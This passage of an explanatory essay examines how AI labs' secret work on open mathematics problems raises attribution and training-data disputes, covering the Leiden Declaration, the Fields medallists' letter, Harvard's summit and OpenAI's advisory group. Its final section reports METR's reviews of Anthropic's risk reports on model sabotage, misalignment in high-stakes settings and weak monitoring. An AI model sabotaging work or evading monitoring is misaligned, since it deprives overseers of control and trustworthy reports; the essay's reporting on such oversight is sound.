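A company that sells research tools and also does research may learn from its customers which problems are close to being solved. Defenders can reply that famous open problems are public, that OpenAI has as much right to work on them as anyone else, and that users can opt out of training. This answers the complaint about competing with customers, but users who opt out still don't learn what happened to their earlier conversations.

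Amazon had a similar conflict of interest, because it competed with the independent sellers on its website and could see their sales data. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would not use the sellers' non-public data in its own retail business, and it accepted an independent trustee to monitor compliance. The Commission did not make Amazon publish the data. OpenAI could similarly promise not to train its research models on customers' unpublished work, and have an outsider check that it complies.

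#### Judging models that nobody else can use

Governments, employers and students make decisions that depend on what AI will soon be able to do, but the most capable models are often unreleased. Discoveries made with these models give outsiders some evidence of what they can do, but the company chooses which discoveries to announce. OpenAI argues that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields. These evaluations also benefit the public, which learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI model could solve a Millennium Prize problem, well before anyone outside the company could use it.

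This early warning would be more useful if people knew whether the model had invented the decisive step or found it in somebody's draft.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists

The Leiden Declaration came out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing it and published it on 2 June 2026. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by 11 June, according to Harris.

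The paper calls on mathematical societies to insist that nobody uses material as training data without consent, and that publishing agreements let authors opt out. It doesn't ask developers to publish the data, but a right to refuse is hard to enforce without disclosure, because authors who can't find out what a company trained on can't tell whether it respected their refusal. The paper also calls for governments to fund public computing and for universities to host laboratories independent of industry. If this led to strong open models, mathematicians could avoid some of the secrecy without any company changing its policy.

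For work that uses AI, Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to look for the sources that made a result possible and to state explicitly when they cannot attribute it satisfactorily. A company could follow the same rule. Writing "we could not establish whether this lemma was in the training data" would take OpenAI very little effort and would be more informative than saying nothing.

#### "A severe misalignment"

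On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, reproduced it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists argue that the push to solve problems as benchmarks harms mathematics, because a solved problem is valuable mainly for the understanding people gain from it. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work, and say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

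The declaration contains few specific demands, and none about training data or closed models. The medallists wrote it within about a week, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

Tao's signature was notable because he had been among the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and thought companies were increasingly racing to develop powerful AI regardless of its value to society. The same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

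#### Gowers and the other critics

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. He agreed with much of it and thought that mathematics was in crisis, but he objected to its ranking of understanding above solving problems. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems because it helps them understand. Gowers places himself nearer the first group and didn't want to tell its members that their mathematical temperament was wrong.

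To illustrate the point on which he and the medallists agree, he tells a story from when he was about 11. While trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote down the differences between the neighbouring cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He worked out that the same process applied to nth powers always ends in n!, a result mathematicians had long known. He could not claim priority, but the discovery helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it.

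Gowers also disclosed his ties to OpenAI. He has contacts in its mathematics group, receives early access to some models and uses its Pro models free of charge, but the company has never paid him.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected the declaration more firmly. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that people's idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, yet mathematicians rely on it. Nguyen also compares mathematical problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once attracted great effort and large rewards but which anyone with a satellite receiver can now do. He writes that if celebrated problems are easy for machines, that would itself be a discovery.

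Nguyen makes a good case for using proofs that nobody fully understands. But his last point depends on where the ideas come from. If the ingenious step in a proof was already in the machine's training data, the proof does not show that the machine can do without exceptional human ingenuity. People who share Nguyen's enthusiasm therefore have as much reason to want the data examined as people who signed the declaration.

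M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, criticised the medallists on different grounds in the same post. He found it naive to complain that corporations have commercial aims, and pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans was also sceptical, comparing the medallists' worry to the old fear that people who looked things up online would no longer come across interesting books on nearby library shelves. He accepts that people did lose that experience, but writes that he hasn't been to a library for decades.

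#### The Harvard summit

Doğan wanted mathematicians to reform their own system of rewards, and a month later a group of them proposed ways to do so. Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments credit people who turn an AI proof into readable mathematics, and those who find an independent proof or make partial progress that overlaps with AI-generated work.

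This would help someone like Thom, who would get some credit for months of work on the expander matching problem even though OpenAI published a solution first. It would also make some disputes less bitter, because mathematicians would lose less when a company published before them. But it would not show whether a model had learned from a private draft, or give users more control over what they type into ChatGPT.

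The participants also suggest that papers using a result should cite whichever reference helps the reader most, while new expositions should cite earlier ones. That is practical, but over time a polished account by someone who did not discover an idea could become its most cited source. AGMAI's rule that a lab should cite the paper that introduced an idea protects the originator better. Harvard CMSA recommends lasting partnerships with industry but wants mathematicians to guide them.

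### The withheld results and the Advisory Group

In response to the medallists' declaration, OpenAI approached the mathematicians who went on to form AGMAI. The group includes Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, and Gowers, who had not. Another member, Ulrike Tillmann, is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union and wrote the union's endorsement of the Leiden Declaration.

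Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, insists that the group is independent. Nobody else takes part in its conversations, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides its technical and legal support, and the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He admits that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, that companies can ignore the group's advice, and that they will try to use whatever it says for good publicity. But he writes that mathematicians could hardly complain about a company's behaviour if they had refused to answer when it asked how to behave better.

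A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested. OpenAI also said from the start that the group would not be responsible for advising it on how fast to advance its internal work in mathematics.

#### More than 100 results without details

OpenAI introduced the group on 21 September in a post that also mentioned more than 100 results it had not yet released. OpenAI wrote that the pace of its model's progress had surprised its mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field. It published the results 15 days later.

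The delay was useful because it gave OpenAI time to take advice before publishing. The quick release of the August results had led to complaints about missing citations. But the partial disclosure was awkward for mathematicians. Anyone close to finishing a proof had to decide whether to rush it out, carry on as planned or give up, without knowing whether OpenAI already had one. If a mathematician posted a proof on 30 September and OpenAI's manuscript on the same problem appeared a week later, outsiders could not tell from the announcement which result came first.

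OpenAI could have avoided both difficulties without releasing an unfinished paper. A list of the solved problems would have let people plan their work, and publishing a hash of each manuscript would have fixed the date of each proof. The list would have revealed some information, since knowing that a model has solved a problem suggests that the problem is within reach. OpenAI had started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour of this kind.

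AGMAI recommends that labs release significant results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them, with existing non-profit institutions deciding how to spend the money. In October OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results.

#### The request to stop closed testing

Before its recommendations, AGMAI asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and says it does not endorse the practice. OpenAI declined this request.

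There is a good argument for asking companies to release a new model before testing it on open problems. A company that tests a model on hundreds of these problems before anyone else can use it gets the first chance at every result the model can produce. If it released the model first, the specialists who had developed a problem could use the model themselves, recognise ideas from the literature and explain the proof. Credit would also be spread more widely, although mainly among people who could afford the model.

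A company has to test a model before release to find out what it can do, and difficult open problems are among the few tests still hard enough for the best models. Holding back a model with dangerous abilities may be the responsible choice, but if labs stopped trying such models on mathematics, outsiders would know less about what future models might be able to do. As a compromise, an independent body could choose the problems, run the closed model and publish every attempt, much as First Proof does with its contests.

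Even full compliance would leave the training data closed, so mathematicians still could not search what a released model had learned from.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI safety researchers have more experience than mathematicians in examining material that a developer will not publish. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

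Anthropic published its next major risk report, which is 186 pages long, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses that section using the report's internal version.

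Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

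Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal report without the broader access that Anthropic later gave METR. Even so, reading the missing examples was enough to change their view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, even though the conclusions were unflattering.

#### A conclusion without its evidence

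METR's next assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the public version of the August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

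The two versions are consistent but leave different impressions. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain where they mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially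 necessary. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

#### Would this work for training data?

METR's experience suggests that confidential access, even when limited, can produce better answers than published summaries. The experience also undermines the objection that a frontier company cannot let outsiders see its secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and access similar to its own staff's. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

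Redactions should do less damage in a dispute over a proof than in a risk assessment. METR had to weigh many pieces of evidence to estimate a risk, so a reader who could not see them could not follow the reasoning. An auditor looking for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts would have a much narrower question to answer. The auditor could report whether the drafts were in the training data and, if so, when OpenAI added them, without revealing anything about the rest of the corpus. The auditor could also show any match to Buckmaster and Alpöge, since they wrote it.

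The harder problem is independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Mathematicians would have the same problem, since many of those best qualified to recognise an idea have friends or former students at the company, or have been using its models for free.

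Conflicts of this kind are manageable if the auditors disclose them, as Gowers did, and if the person who complained can choose one of the auditors. Access that the company can withdraw is a more serious problem, because the company could cooperate with easy inquiries and refuse the one most likely to embarrass it. A developer could prevent this by promising in its terms of service that any user with a plausible complaint can have an outside auditor search the training data for their work, and that the company cannot edit the auditor's answer.
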